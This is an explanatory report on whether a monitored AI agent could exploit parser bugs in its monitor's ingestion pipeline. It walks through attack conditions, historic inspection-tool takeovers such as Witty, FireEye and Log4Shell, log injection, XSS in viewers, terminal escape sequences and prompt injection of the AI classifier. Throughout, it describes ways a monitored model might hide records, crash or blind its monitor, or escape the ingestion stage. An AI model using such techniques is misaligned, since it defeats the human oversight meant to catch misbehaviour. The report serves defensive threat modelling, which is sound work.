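# Whether a monitored AI system could find and exploit its monitor's parser bugs

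## What is a monitor's parser, and how can data become an attack on it?

An AI monitor is software that records what another AI system, the *monitored model*, does and checks the record for signs of misbehaviour. The monitored model is usually an agent, which is a system that pursues a goal by calling tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and picks the next call without waiting for a person. Often a second AI model checks the record by scoring it, and can raise an alarm. The *monitor* is all of the software that observes the monitored model, including this second model.

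Before a second model can score anything, ordinary code called a *parser* has to turn the record from a stream of characters into fields, values and lists. Parsers have a long history of bugs, some of which let whoever writes the input take control of the program that reads it. The monitored model writes much of its monitor's input, so a capable model might find a bug in the monitor's parsers and exploit it using only its own output, perhaps even where the connection to the monitor carries data only one way.

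### A transcript's route to the screen

A coding agent repairing a company's billing program opens files, runs commands, writes code and reasons in text between steps. All of this counts as log material under the definition in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), which includes the model's inputs and outputs, the environment's replies (such as terminal output) and metadata such as timestamps. *A^2E* (2026), a system for auditing agents, records activity at points that the agent's software framework already exposes, so the record does not depend on the agent's own account.

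In that arrangement, the model controls its reasoning and commands, but the framework supplies the field names and the time. The model also indirectly controls much of the terminal output, because it can create a file with contents of its choice and then print it.

In the running example, the framework writes each step as a record in JSON, a text format for named values and lists, which can nest inside one another. A log collector picks up the records and sends them over a one-way link. At the receiving end, software decodes and stores them, a classifier (here an AI model) scores how suspicious they are, and a person reads the most suspicious ones in a log viewer.

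| Stage | Side of the link | What code does with text the model chose | Does it parse that text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript writer | Monitored | Adds quotation marks and escapes special characters; reads tool-call arguments, which models often write as JSON themselves | Yes |
| Log collector | Monitored | Splits the file into records, reads fields, attaches a routing label | Yes |
| One-way link | Between the two | Hardware moves the bits; a proxy program at each end packs and unpacks messages | Hardware no, proxies at least the message framing |
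| Decoder | Monitor | Decompresses the data, checks the character encoding, turns JSON into objects in memory | Yes |
| Store | Monitor | Builds database commands, indexes words for search | Yes |
| Classifier | Monitor | Cuts text into tokens (word fragments) and places them in a prompt | Yes, before the AI model runs |
| Log viewer | Monitor | Turns text into a page that a browser draws | Yes |

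The receiving proxy, the decoder and the store form the *ingestion stage*, the part of the monitor that handles data before anything evaluates it. The collector serves the monitor but runs on the monitored side. Whoever takes it over can falsify records before they cross the link. They can also send arbitrary raw bytes over the link, whereas the model by itself could only fill in values inside well-formed JSON.

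The answer in nearly every row is yes, which is normal. *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* (Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues, 2017) argues that any program statement that touches input may be parsing. It also distinguishes random corruption, which mostly causes crashes, from deliberately crafted input, which can make a program carry out computation its developers never intended. Testing against random corruption gives little assurance about crafted input.

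The choice of format also matters. XML, an older format for structured documents, lets a document instruct its parser to substitute text or fetch outside files before anyone has checked the whole document. JSON has no such feature. Bratus and colleagues counted 850 catalogued vulnerabilities related to XML and 96 related to JSON, though the counts don't account for how widely people used each format or how hard they searched for bugs. The running example uses JSON, one of the better choices.

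### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is any departure of a program from what its developers meant it to do. Most bugs are only a nuisance. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, defines a *vulnerability* as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, extends the word to weak procedures and controls. A narrower definition is enough for parsers, where a *vulnerability* is a bug that lets someone who controls the input break a security rule. It is a *zero-day* if the software's maintainers do not know about it. An *exploit* is an input that uses a vulnerability to achieve a chosen effect beyond a crash.

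Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* explains how a vulnerability becomes an exploit. Developers have an intended machine in mind, with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Their program imitates that machine on a general-purpose computer, which has far more possible states. A bug can push the computer into what Dullien calls a "weird state", one that corresponds to nothing in the intended machine. The program's ordinary code keeps running on this state, and each further piece of input changes it again. In effect, the input becomes a program and the parser becomes the computer that runs it. An exploit is a sequence of inputs that steers this accidental computer into breaking a security rule.

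Whether such a sequence exists can depend on details that look trivial. Dullien wrote two versions of a small server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a password. One version keeps them in a plain array, and the other in linked lists, where each entry holds the memory location of the next. He then supposed that an attacker could flip one bit of memory, once. That was enough to extract someone else's secret from the linked-list version, though the attack relied on knowing exactly how the program laid out its data. The flip gave no significant advantage against the array version, because an attacker without it could do as well by sending at most 10,000 extra messages. A bug report alone is therefore not enough to determine how dangerous the bug is.

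### Memory corruption and injection

Two families of vulnerability matter most for the running example. In *memory corruption*, input makes a program read or write memory that it should not touch. MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives an example of improper writing in which code saves four identification numbers to an array with room for three. The fourth number overwrites whatever comes next in memory. If that memory determines which instruction the processor runs next, a well-chosen fourth number can redirect the program.

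The code in another of the catalogue's examples could easily appear in a log viewer. It prepares text for a web page by replacing each ampersand with a five-character sequence, but reserves only four characters of space for each character of input. A string with enough ampersands therefore overruns the space, even though every character in it is ordinary text. C and C++ permit such errors. Languages that manage memory automatically mostly prevent them, although MITRE warns that programs in those languages may still call components written in C.

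In an *injection bug*, a program wrongly treats data as a command, a query or a trusted object. MITRE's *CWE-74* gives the example of a web program that lists a user's files by pasting the user's name into an operating-system command. On Unix systems a semicolon separates commands, so a "name" that contains one can add a second command. A line break can do the same kind of damage in a log. If the collector treats each line as one record and an upstream component has failed to escape the line breaks in the model's text, a single entry becomes two, and the model has written all of the second one, including its envelope. Injection bugs don't require memory corruption, so they can occur in any programming language, and an attacker can exploit them without knowing the memory layout.

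### What a one-way link stops

A *one-way link* carries data from the monitored side to the monitor and nothing back. The hardware that enforces this is a data diode, often a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other. Commercial products add software to this hardware. NIST's glossary entry for *unidirectional gateway* describes hardware that is physically unable to return any information, together with software that copies databases and imitates servers. The software is needed because common network protocols require the receiver to confirm what has arrived. Owl Cyber Defense's *What is a Data Diode & How Do Data Diodes Work?* describes a proxy on each side that handles this two-way exchange locally, so that only the payload crosses. The company says this blocks malicious data hidden in packet headers, but a transcript travels in the payload, which still crosses.

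The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists the central monitoring of several separate networks among the purposes of cross domain solutions, the systems that join networks of differing sensitivity. It lists diodes and content filters as separate components of these systems. OPSWAT, which sells both, makes the same distinction, saying that the diode guarantees the direction of data flow and filters determine what may cross. A diode by itself passes harmful records as readily as harmless ones. The New Zealand intelligence agency GCSB advises government bodies to also watch the volume of traffic through a diode, because a sudden change can be a sign of malicious activity.

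A one-way link prevents the sender from receiving any reply. This would stop an attack using Heartbleed, a famous bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. Bratus and colleagues trace the bug to two length fields that should have agreed but that the code never compared. A sender could transmit a four-byte message, claim that it held 65,535 bytes, and receive that much of the server's memory in the reply. The attack on Dullien's linked lists also fails across a one-way link, since the attacker must read a secret in the server's output. Bugs that disclose information are therefore of little use to an attacker behind such a link, at least by themselves, but bugs that change what the monitor does remain just as useful. The sender can also keep transmitting after a takeover, so code running on the far side could receive new instructions, though it could not report back.

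### Four outcomes, from a crash to an escape

The mildest outcome is that the monitor crashes. A crash is easy to notice, and it only delays some work if the agent has to stop whenever monitoring stops. If the agent can carry on, it gains a period without oversight. The monitor cannot halt the agent over the one-way link, so somebody has to provide another way to stop it.

A missing or altered record is worse, because everything may appear to be in order. The classifier scores what it receives, and the person at the viewer sees a tidy transcript with one command missing. MITRE lists hidden activity among the common consequences of injection.

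The third outcome is that the attacker's code runs inside the ingestion stage. It can then rewrite stored records, discard new ones as they arrive and give the classifier clean text indefinitely. The fourth is that the attacker gets beyond the ingestion stage, to the classifier's machine, the wider company network or the computer of the person reading the logs. That person's computer may have an ordinary internet connection, which would restore the return path that the diode had removed.

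Flaws in a single product can span most of this range. Fluent Bit is a widely used log collector. According to SecurityWeek, its input plugins gather records, its output plugins deliver them, and a tag on each record is used to route it. Oligo Security's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Fluent Bit Expose Cloud Environments to Remote Takeover* reported several flaws. Attackers could use overlong names for containers (packaged programs that run in isolation from one another) to crash the collector or run code in it. The collector also built file names from unchecked tags, which allowed attackers to overwrite files, alter logs and, in many configurations, run code. Oligo Security says some of the flaws had exposed cloud systems for more than eight years. Fluent Bit was a serious target because, as SiliconANGLE's *Oligo report uncovers critical Fluent Bit flaws exposing cloud workloads* (2025) points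 out, it sits directly on the path by which untrusted data enters. The flaws show what attackers could have done to a log collector, but they don't show whether anyone has taken over a monitor this way.

### Steering the monitor's AI model with words

A monitored model can also mislead its monitor without exploiting a software bug, by writing text that persuades or instructs the AI classifier that scores the transcript. For example, it might write a plausible excuse for a suspicious command or a sentence telling the classifier to give a low score. In this case every parser works correctly, and the classifier receives exactly what the model wrote but gives it the wrong score.

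MITRE files prompt injection under the same heading as command injection, and both do mix data with instructions, but the remedies differ. In MITRE's example, the program expects two catalogue numbers, so it can reject anything that does not have that form. A monitor cannot require a transcript to fit a rigid pattern, because its job is to inspect free text. Some cases are borderline. The fault is an injection bug if code in the classifier stage converts characters typed by the monitored model into the special markers that separate instructions from material under review, whereas it is persuasion if the text merely talks about instructions and the monitor's AI model complies.

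### What an attack through the parser needs

According to IEEE's *Vulnerability*, a vulnerability does harm only when a capable attacker has a path to the flaw. For a monitored model that is trying to attack, these two requirements expand into six conditions, all of which must hold.

1. A reachable vulnerability exists. An agent with no right to create containers cannot trigger a bug in the handling of container names. The Fluent Bit flaw in file names, according to SecurityWeek, affected only configurations that left out a particular setting.
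2. The model knows enough about the monitor's software, which may mean the product, the version and the settings. Ideally it has a *local replica*, a copy that it can run and test in private.
3. The model finds the bug. Searchers depend heavily on a *crash oracle*, a tool that reports reliably whether a test input caused a memory error. A replica can supply one; the real monitor, behind its link, does not.
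4. The model builds an exploit. Dullien holds that, given enough time to prepare, a bug that nobody can exploit is the exception.
5. The exploit works without feedback and within a few attempts. At the extreme it is a *one-shot exploit*, delivered once, complete in itself, with no replies from the target. *Address randomisation* (ASLR, or KASLR in the core of the operating system) places code and data at unpredictable memory addresses, and attackers commonly defeat it with an *information leak*, a reply or flaw that reveals those addresses.
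6. Isolation does not contain the result. A *sandbox*, a restricted environment, limits what a compromised program can reach.

The chance that one attempt succeeds is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆, where each factor is the probability of a condition given that the earlier ones hold. The product would be about 1.6 per cent if every factor were one half, and 53 per cent if every factor were nine tenths. These values are illustrative, but they show that the result depends heavily on the factors, which nobody has measured for a real monitor. The factors tend to rise and fall together. For example, a monitor built on a public, open-source decoder may give the model the code, a replica and a crash oracle to search with, which raises the second, third and fourth factors at once.

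The conditions also matter more for some outcomes than for others. To crash a decoder, the model needs only an input that triggers the bug, so the fourth condition barely applies and the fifth is much easier to meet. Exploiting an injection bug to forge a record can work without knowing any memory addresses. All six conditions apply in full to the most severe case, in which memory corruption lets the attacker run code and then escape the ingestion stage.

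## Have security monitors been taken over through the data they inspect?

Attackers have taken over security monitors through the data those monitors inspect. The closest precedent for an attack by a monitored model is the Witty worm of March 2004, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It infected about 12,000 machines by exploiting the software that watched their network traffic for attacks. A single packet could infect a machine, and the sender needed no reply.

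### The Witty worm

The software came from Internet Security Systems (ISS), a US company whose RealSecure and BlackICE products ranged from desktop firewalls to dedicated network sensors. These products shared a component that read the traffic of particular applications, including the instant messenger ICQ. According to ISS's *Vulnerability in ICQ Parsing in ISS Products* (2004), the component parsed messaging protocols to detect attacks on messaging software. It did so even if nobody on the network used ICQ.

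The ICQ parser had a buffer overflow, a type of memory-corruption bug. It copied names and email addresses into a 512-byte space without checking their length, according to *Internet Security Systems PAM ICQ Server Response Processing Vulnerability* (Maiffret, 2004), an advisory from the security firm eEye. A developer of the parser later explained the mistake on the Errata Security blog (2014). Parts of ICQ were undocumented, so the programmers had added debugging code to work out what those parts contained, and had never meant to ship it.

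The component treated a packet as an ICQ reply based on one number in its header, which the sender chooses. It did not check whether an ICQ conversation was in progress because, as Maiffret notes, keeping track of conversations would slow an inspection product too much. The packets used UDP, which does not require the sender to wait for confirmation. In its tests, eEye took over a BlackICE installation even at the "paranoid" setting. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Internet Security Systems Protocol Analysis Module (PAM) does not properly handle ICQ* (2004), the products ran with SYSTEM privileges on Windows, so the attacker's code then had full control of the machine.

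The worm could infect some of the products through packets addressed to other machines. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) points out that a sensor passively watching a network link would also analyse ICQ packets passing along it, so the worm could infect the sensor too. A monitor behind a one-way link is in a very similar position.

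eEye reported the bug to ISS on 8 March. Weaver and Ellis (2004), in *Analyzing the Attacker*, date the patched versions to 9 March, although the ISS alert of 18 March still listed the fixes for two BlackICE products as coming soon. eEye published its advisory on the afternoon of 18 March, Pacific time. The worm appeared at 8:45 the following evening, about 29 hours later.

Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, recorded the outbreak with a "network telescope", a block containing about 1 in 256 of all internet addresses. Almost no real machines use these addresses, so nearly all traffic to them is suspect. They saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds and a peak after about 45 minutes, and estimated that at most 12,000 machines were infected in total. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post from the security firm F-Secure, argued that this was too low because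 the worm wrecked many machines before they had sent much traffic, and others were hidden behind firewalls.

An infected machine sent out 20,000 copies of the worm, overwrote a random piece of its own disk, and repeated the cycle until it crashed. Half of the infected machines had stopped transmitting within twelve hours. Weaver and Ellis mention several possible motives, including blinding ISS sensors before a different attack. They offer no direct evidence for this one, but the worm did blind the sensors it reached.

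### What Witty's author had to know

The worm relied on fixed memory locations, so according to Weaver and Ellis it could infect only machines running one exact version of the ISS component and might just crash those running older versions. The exploit was easy to build for the right version because the products used none of the overflow protections that already existed in 2004 and the memory layout was not randomized. According to the CERT Coordination Center, a third ISS product line, Proventia, contained the same vulnerable code, but the worm did not infect it.

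Weaver and Ellis infer from the worm's lack of serious bugs that its author had tested it. Testing would have taken only a couple of computers, serving as a local replica of the targets. The author could not have gotten feedback from the real targets beforehand, because vulnerable and patched machines responded identically to every probe except the exploit itself.

The short interval between advisory and worm made several analysts suspect inside knowledge. Schneier (2004), in *The Witty Worm*, thought that the author had either known of the vulnerability in advance or worked very quickly. Weaver and Ellis considered five explanations:

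- The author had found the bug independently, in which case it is odd to have waited until a patch existed.
- The author had worked backwards from the patch before the advisory appeared, though the BlackICE release notes gave no hint of a security fix.
- The author had seen the advisory early, as an insider or by breaking into the communications of ISS or eEye.
- Most of the worm already existed and needed only a suitable bug.
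- The author was simply fast, which they considered plausible for someone with the necessary skills.

Kumar and colleagues traced 135 infected machines to a single US military installation and found that 110 of them had shown up within ten seconds of the start. Random sending seemed far too slow to explain this, so they concluded that the worm's author had begun with a list of known targets. They speculated that the author was an ISS insider who knew where the products were in use. McLellan (2005) called the allegation gratuitous in *analysis of the Witty worm*. Roberts reported in eWEEK that ISS declined to comment on it.

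Ten years after the outbreak, Errata Security (2014) argued in another post that the worm had no list of targets. A sensor that watches 16 million addresses is 16 million times as likely to see a randomly addressed packet as a machine with one address, so the worm would have infected the sensors first even without a list. As evidence, the post cites the scraps of memory that the worm used as padding. Each infected machine passed its own scraps on to the machines infected through it, so a list of a hundred targets should have left about a hundred distinct patterns, but Errata Security found two.

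Kumar and colleagues had considered and rejected passive sensors as an explanation, because many of the machines began sending before any worm packet had reached their local block of addresses. But according to Errata Security, the Army ran sensors at many bases and gave them all addresses belonging to the one installation that managed them, so a sensor's address was a poor guide to which traffic it inspected. This explanation seems better because it accounts for both the speed and the shared addresses, though it comes from a blog on which one of the parser's developers writes, and ISS's reputation was at stake.

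If that is right, Witty's author needed to know the parser in detail but almost nothing about who ran it or where. The author may not have had to find the bug either, since the advisory came out before some customers had installed the fix. A monitor whose operators are slow to patch would give a model the same opportunity.

### Later cases

Researchers and attackers have since found similar flaws in several kinds of inspection software.

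| Product | What it was parsing | Privileges gained | Did the attacker need a reply? | Demonstrated or used in attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FireEye network appliance, 2015 | Java archives copied from network traffic | A malware-analysis account, then full control | No | Demonstrated |
| Microsoft's malware scanner, 2017 | JavaScript in scanned files | SYSTEM | No | Demonstrated; Microsoft knew of no attacks at disclosure |
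| Barracuda email gateway, 2023 | Names of files inside an attached archive | Those of the gateway software | No, for the initial takeover | Used in attacks |
| Fluent Bit, 2024 | Requests to its management interface | Those of the collector | It needed a network connection to that interface | Demonstrated as a crash |
| Fluent Bit, 2025 | Container names and record tags, among other inputs | Those of the collector | No, for overwriting files through tags | Demonstrated |
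| ImunifyAV web-server scanner, 2025 | Disguised PHP code in scanned files | Full control, where the scanner ran as root | No | Demonstrated |

Of these, the FireEye appliance is the most similar to an AI monitor. It received a copy of a network's traffic and scanned the files in it for malware. In *FireEye Exploitation*, Ormandy (2015) describes how he and Natalie Silvanovich, both of Google's Project Zero, took one over in a laboratory. The appliance examined Java programs with an open-source decompiler, which turns compiled code back into readable code. Malware authors often scramble the text inside their programs, and the decompiler unscrambled it by running parts of the program it was examining. A file that imitated scrambled code could therefore make the appliance run an attacker's commands.

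Ormandy extracted the decompiler from the appliance to study it, and produced a working file after some trial and error. His first commands ran under the account that handled malware analysis, and a second flaw then gave him full control. FireEye, which had supplied the test equipment, released temporary mitigations within hours and fixed the first flaw within two days.

In the demonstration, an outgoing connection from the appliance showed that the commands had run. The takeover did not depend on this connection, but Ormandy notes that these appliances usually had a second network interface, connected to the internet for updates and management, through which a compromised appliance could connect back to the attacker.

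CVE-2017-0290, the flaw in Microsoft's scanner, was in the interpreter that ran suspicious JavaScript to check what it would do. Ormandy and Silvanovich found that the interpreter could treat one type of object as another, which corrupted memory. The scanner ran outside any sandbox and checked new files automatically, so an email could trigger the bug before anyone opened it. The ImunifyAV flaw, CVE-2025-65530, was in the routine that decoded disguised PHP code. That routine could call functions specified in the scanned file.

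All three scanners ran part of a suspect file to reveal its disguised contents. If an agent writes compressed or encoded text into its transcript, the designer of an AI monitor may likewise want the ingestion stage to unpack that text before the classifier reads it. Each unpacking step adds more code that the agent could attack.

Real attackers took over Barracuda's gateway, which scanned email for companies. The gateway built an operating-system command from the names of files inside an attached archive without checking them properly, an injection bug known as CVE-2023-2868. The attackers had been using the bug since at least October 2022, but Barracuda didn't discover this until May 2023. Mandiant, which investigated, attributed the campaign to a group linked to China. The attackers needed only an email to take over a gateway, but they then made the gateways connect out to them so that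 they could spy on the victims. A one-way link into the gateway, with no other connections, would have prevented those outbound connections but not the initial takeover.

The Fluent Bit flaws that Oligo Security reported in 2025 fit the running example better than the 2024 flaw, CVE-2024-4323, because they involved names and tags that travel with the records. The 2024 flaw was in the web interface administrators use to manage the collector, which a model that can only write log entries cannot reach. A count of all the vulnerabilities in a logging product will therefore overstate how many can be exploited through log data.

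### Why inspection tools make exposed targets

An inspection tool has to process input that most programs can refuse because it looks wrong, since its owner bought it to examine such input. Before patching, ISS's customers could protect themselves by blocking packets that looked like ICQ, but they then lost both the use of ICQ and the inspection of its traffic.

Inspection tools also tend to support more and more formats over time. Ormandy lists separate helper programs in the FireEye appliance for Flash files, Mac disk images, PNG pictures and Java archives. Several were outside projects that FireEye had adopted, and he saw no obvious reason to believe that the Java decompiler was safe on hostile files. The ICQ parser had a related weakness because its developers were partly guessing at the protocol. A monitoring company can easily end up responsible for code it knows little about, written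 for a format that few of its customers use.

A successful attack on such a tool gives the attacker broad access. The scanner often runs with high privileges so that it can read every file, and a network sensor receives everyone's traffic. Ormandy describes a tap of this kind as one of the most privileged machines on a network, with access to passwords, email and confidential attachments, and in some configurations the ability to alter traffic.

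An AI monitor cannot avoid the first of these problems, because it has to accept odd transcripts, which are the ones most worth reading. Whether it has the others depends largely on its designers. A monitor that accepts only JSON needs far fewer parsers than FireEye's appliance did, and the code that decodes a transcript does not need administrator rights.

### Limits of the precedent

People found and exploited all of these bugs, and they could usually obtain the product. FireEye lent Project Zero an appliance. BlackICE was a commercial desktop program, so Witty's author could have tested against it at home. A monitored model may have neither a copy of its monitor nor a private place to test one.

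Witty's misses also had no consequences for its author. Only about 12,000 of 4.3 billion addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so about one random packet in 360,000 was addressed to one of them. A monitored model has the advantage of a single target that it knows its output will reach, but a failed attempt stays in the record for someone to find.

Defences against memory corruption have improved since 2004, so a bug like the one in the ICQ parser would be harder to exploit today. Those defences would have done little to protect FireEye or Barracuda, because neither attack depended on memory layout. The form of the input matters too. Witty used a raw network packet and the FireEye attack used a compiled program, whereas the model in the running example writes text inside JSON. Text was enough to exploit Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging library, but most of the cases here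 don't show whether text would be enough.

These cases also can't show how often such attacks succeed, because nobody has counted the attacks that failed or the inspection products that researchers examined without finding a way in. Attacks that nobody noticed are missing too, which would bias an estimate in the other direction. Witty was obvious within minutes because it destroyed its victims' disks and flooded the internet with traffic, whereas Barracuda's attackers stole email for about seven months before they were detected. An attacker who wanted only to delete a few records from a monitor would leave much less evidence.

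## Can plain text carry an exploit?

Plain text can carry an exploit if a program that handles it treats some characters as instructions or mismanages memory while decoding them. The clearest case is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library. Plain text can also trigger several other classes of bug in a monitor, most of which don't involve memory corruption. Some of these bugs can be exploited only if the monitor connects to a machine the attacker controls, which a well-isolated monitor cannot do.

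### Log4Shell

Log4j is a library that many Java programs use to write log messages. It supports "lookups", short expressions that it replaces with values such as a user's login name. Lookups are useful in the configuration files that administrators write, but Log4j also evaluated them inside logged messages, which often contain text from strangers. Fastly, a company that delivers web content, notes that developers would generally expect a logging library to treat messages only as data.

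One type of lookup used JNDI, a Java interface for fetching information from directory servers. If an attacker got the right expression into any logged field, such as a username, Log4j contacted a server the attacker chose. That server could direct Log4j to Java code, which Log4j then downloaded and ran. Apache, the foundation that maintains Log4j, gave this flaw (CVE-2021-44228) the maximum severity score of 10. *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities* (2021), an advisory by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and seven other agencies, cites public reports that attackers began using the flaw around 1 December 2021, nine days before its disclosure.

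Cloudflare, another web delivery company, pointed out that the text could pass harmlessly through one system and trigger the bug in a second one that indexed it, even if the second had no direct exposure to the internet. A monitor's store is in the same position as that second system. In *How Cloudflare security responded to Log4j 2 vulnerability*, Shah and Calderon (2021) report that Cloudflare's own vulnerable software included Logstash, which collects logs, and Elasticsearch, which indexes them for search.

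Cloudflare also saw the exploit pattern up to 1,000 times a second in the logs it forwarded to customers. It offered to remove the pattern before forwarding the logs, but CISA warned that attackers could disguise the pattern in many ways, so no single detection method was reliable.

The best-known form of the exploit needed the logging host to make an outbound connection, because the text contained only a pointer to the attacker's code. That form would have failed on a host with no outbound access, however old its copy of Log4j. Shah and Calderon describe some Cloudflare servers that came close to this. The servers received logs from programs on the company's network, but firewall rules let them connect only to selected internal services, so an exploit could not have fetched the attacker's code. Cloudflare found no evidence of a compromise. CISA recommended that organisations block or restrict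 the outbound protocols that the exploit used.

A one-way link does not provide this protection by itself, because the monitor may have a second connection, to the company network or the internet, through which Log4j could fetch the code. The monitored model would then need a server that the monitor could reach. Arranging this would be hard for an agent without internet access, but much easier for one that can rent a server or write to a public website.

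Blocking connections would not have prevented every attack that text could trigger in Log4j. In some configurations, an expression that referred to itself sent the library into endless recursion until the program ran out of stack memory and crashed (CVE-2021-45105). Apache does not list a connection as a condition for this crash. Such a crash could halt a monitor.

Apache's first patch for the library left a hole in certain configurations. Apache initially rated the hole's severity at 3.7 out of 10, then raised it to 9.0 after researchers found further exploits. Shah and Calderon's team had protected some of its software by changing a setting, a measure Apache later listed as insufficient. Apache eventually removed lookups in messages.

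### Unsafe deserialisation

Programs often save an object from memory as text or bytes and rebuild it later. Rebuilding, or *deserialisation*, is unsafe if the saved data can determine which type of object the program creates, because creating an object may run code. PHP's built-in deserialisation function has also had vulnerabilities of its own, including one that an AI system found.

The case closest to model output is CVE-2025-68664, a flaw in LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. When LangChain saves one of its own objects, it labels the data with a reserved key. Ordinary data may contain the same key, so the saving code has to mark it as data. Two of LangChain's saving functions omitted this step, according to *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities. When LangChain reloaded the saved data, it treated anything with the reserved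 key as one of its own objects.

According to OSV, the most common attack route was through fields of a language model's response. An outsider could control these fields through prompt injection, and LangChain then saved and reloaded them while streaming the output. A monitored model would not need prompt injection because it writes the response itself. OSV also lists affected uses that resemble monitoring, including loading chat messages from recorded runs and applying an automatic evaluator to untrusted runs.

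*CVE-2025-68664* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, dates the disclosure to 23 December 2025 and lists 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 as the fixed versions. Cyata, the security company that reported the flaw, suggests it had gone unnoticed for two and a half years. The JavaScript version of LangChain had the same omission, according to Docker's *CVE-2025-68665*.

The flaw had two limits that matter for a monitor. The model had to control a structured value with named fields, because LangChain would reload an ordinary string as a string even if it looked like an object. The attacker could also create only objects from LangChain's approved packages, though some of these opened files or network connections when created. Within these limits, an attacker could make LangChain load secrets, such as passwords for other services, from the host's environment.

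The severity score of 9.3 mainly reflects this theft of secrets. OSV's entry rates the effect on confidentiality as high, on integrity as low and on availability as none, so the score probably overstates the danger to a monitor that can't send data out. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* gives a more serious assessment, in which the flaw lets remote attackers run arbitrary code. OSV doesn't list that as a direct effect, but it warns that one template format LangChain used to accept can run arbitrary Python code. Red Hat's assessment therefore seems plausible for programs that use the templates they load.

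The bug was in the code that saved the data, but the harm occurred in the code that loaded it. In the running example, the saving code could be the transcript writer on the monitored side of the link, and the loading code could be the decoder in the monitor. A monitor that relies on the transcript writer to mark dangerous data loses that protection if the agent takes over the collector. LangChain's maintainers fixed the saving functions and also restricted what the loading functions accept by default, and the second change would matter more to a monitor.

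Log4j had a deserialisation flaw, CVE-2017-5645, in the component that receives log events from other applications. Apache's advisory describes a crafted binary message that made the receiver run arbitrary code. The attack could work over UDP without a reply, but an agent would first have to take over the collector to send such a message.

### Log viewers and terminals

A log viewer that runs in a web browser has to convert any characters that browsers interpret as markup. If it doesn't, a log entry can contain a script that runs in the browser of whoever opens the log. This is called *cross-site scripting*, or XSS. The script can usually do whatever that person can do in the viewer, which in a monitor might include closing an alert or deleting a record.

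A flaw in Discourse, an open-source discussion platform, shows how text from an AI model can carry an exploit. Discourse uses a language model to help with moderation, and it displayed the model's raw output in the queue where staff review flagged posts. According to *CVE-2026-27740 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model produce a script, which ran when a moderator or administrator viewed the post. The reviewer's screen in an AI monitor serves much the same purpose as that queue, and a monitored model could write such a script without an outside attacker.

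Similar bugs keep appearing in ordinary log viewers. The file server Rejetto HFS recorded the username from each failed login and displayed it to administrators as web markup. VulnCheck's *Rejetto HFS < 3.2.1 Stored XSS in Admin Log Viewer* explains that anyone could plant a script by entering it as the username in a failed login, then use it to create accounts. Zach Hanley of the security firm Horizon3.ai found this bug working with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5301* (2026) records a similar bug in CoolerControl, a program for managing computer fans, and gives it a severity score of 7.6 out of 10.

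The attacker does not need to see any of this happen. In an advisory about the content-management system ci4ms, GitLab calls the system's log-viewer flaw "blind" because the script stays in the log until an administrator opens the page. A one-way link does not protect against this, and the script runs on the reviewer's computer, which may have its own internet connection.

Some people read logs in a terminal, which has a different weakness. Terminals treat certain sequences that start with an invisible control character as instructions to change the text colour, move the cursor or erase part of the screen. A log entry that contains these sequences can overwrite the lines above it, hiding a logged command from the reviewer even though it is still in the file.

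The web server Tomcat did not neutralise these sequences in its log messages, a flaw known as CVE-2025-55754. Apache, which maintains Tomcat, says that on some Windows consoles an attacker could have used a crafted web address to alter the screen and the clipboard, then tried to trick an administrator into running a command. Apache rated the flaw low, while OSV's *CVE-2025-55754* (2025) shows a score of 9.6, which reflects the damage if the trick works. Apache's rating seems more realistic for a full takeover, because the attacker depends on a person's mistake, but hiding a line from a reviewer does not require such a mistake.

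### Patterns that misread or stall

Many monitoring tools search log entries with *regular expressions*, which are patterns describing the text to look for. If a pattern is carelessly written, the tool can treat text from an attacker as text from the logging program.

Plain text could carry an exploit in fail2ban, a program that watches login records and blocks addresses that seem to be attacking. Its pattern for remote logins allowed extra text after the visitor's address, and the login service recorded usernames exactly as visitors typed them. According to an October 2026 entry in GCVE's *CWE-117*, an attacker could exploit this with a crafted username, which could contain somebody else's address. The catalogue lists 241 vulnerabilities under the same weakness, in which a program writes outside input to a log without neutralising special characters.

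JSON prevents this confusion as long as the monitor keeps the fields separate. The danger returns if the monitor joins them into a single line before searching it, perhaps because an older tool expects that format.

A regular expression can also exhaust the processor. When one way of fitting the pattern to the text fails, many matching programs go back and try another, and some patterns give them a huge number of ways to try. For example, a run of *n* identical characters can be divided into consecutive groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, and a badly written pattern may force the program to try all of them before reporting no match. At 100 million attempts per second, 30 characters would take about five seconds and 40 would take about an hour and a half.

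An attacker needs only a short piece of ordinary text for this, but must know or guess the pattern. Monitors use such patterns to remove passwords from transcripts and flag suspicious commands, so there may be many to choose from. Time limits solve most of the problem, and so do matching programs whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. With a time limit, developers must still decide how the monitor handles a record it didn't finish checking, because skipping it would let the model hide things.

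### Memory corruption in text decoders

Decoding text often changes its length, which can cause memory errors. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, a character occupies between one and four bytes. A program that reserves one byte per character will work on plain English but overrun its space on other text. A decoder can also read past the end of a record if the record stops after the first byte of a four-byte character. Deep nesting is also a hazard because some JSON parsers use more stack memory for every level.

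Any of these can crash a decoder written in C or C++. Getting the decoder to run the attacker's code is much harder, especially with text alone. The attacker usually has to place particular numbers in memory, such as the address of an instruction, and the bytes of those numbers may not form valid text. Of the 256 byte values, half are valid UTF-8 on their own, and the rest are valid only in certain combinations. If an address had six random bytes, the chance of all six being valid on their own would be 1 in 64. Real addresses aren't random in this way, and an attacker may have several to choose from.

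Attackers have long known how to write machine code using only letters and digits, so a restriction to text makes an exploit harder but not impossible. Address randomisation adds to the difficulty.

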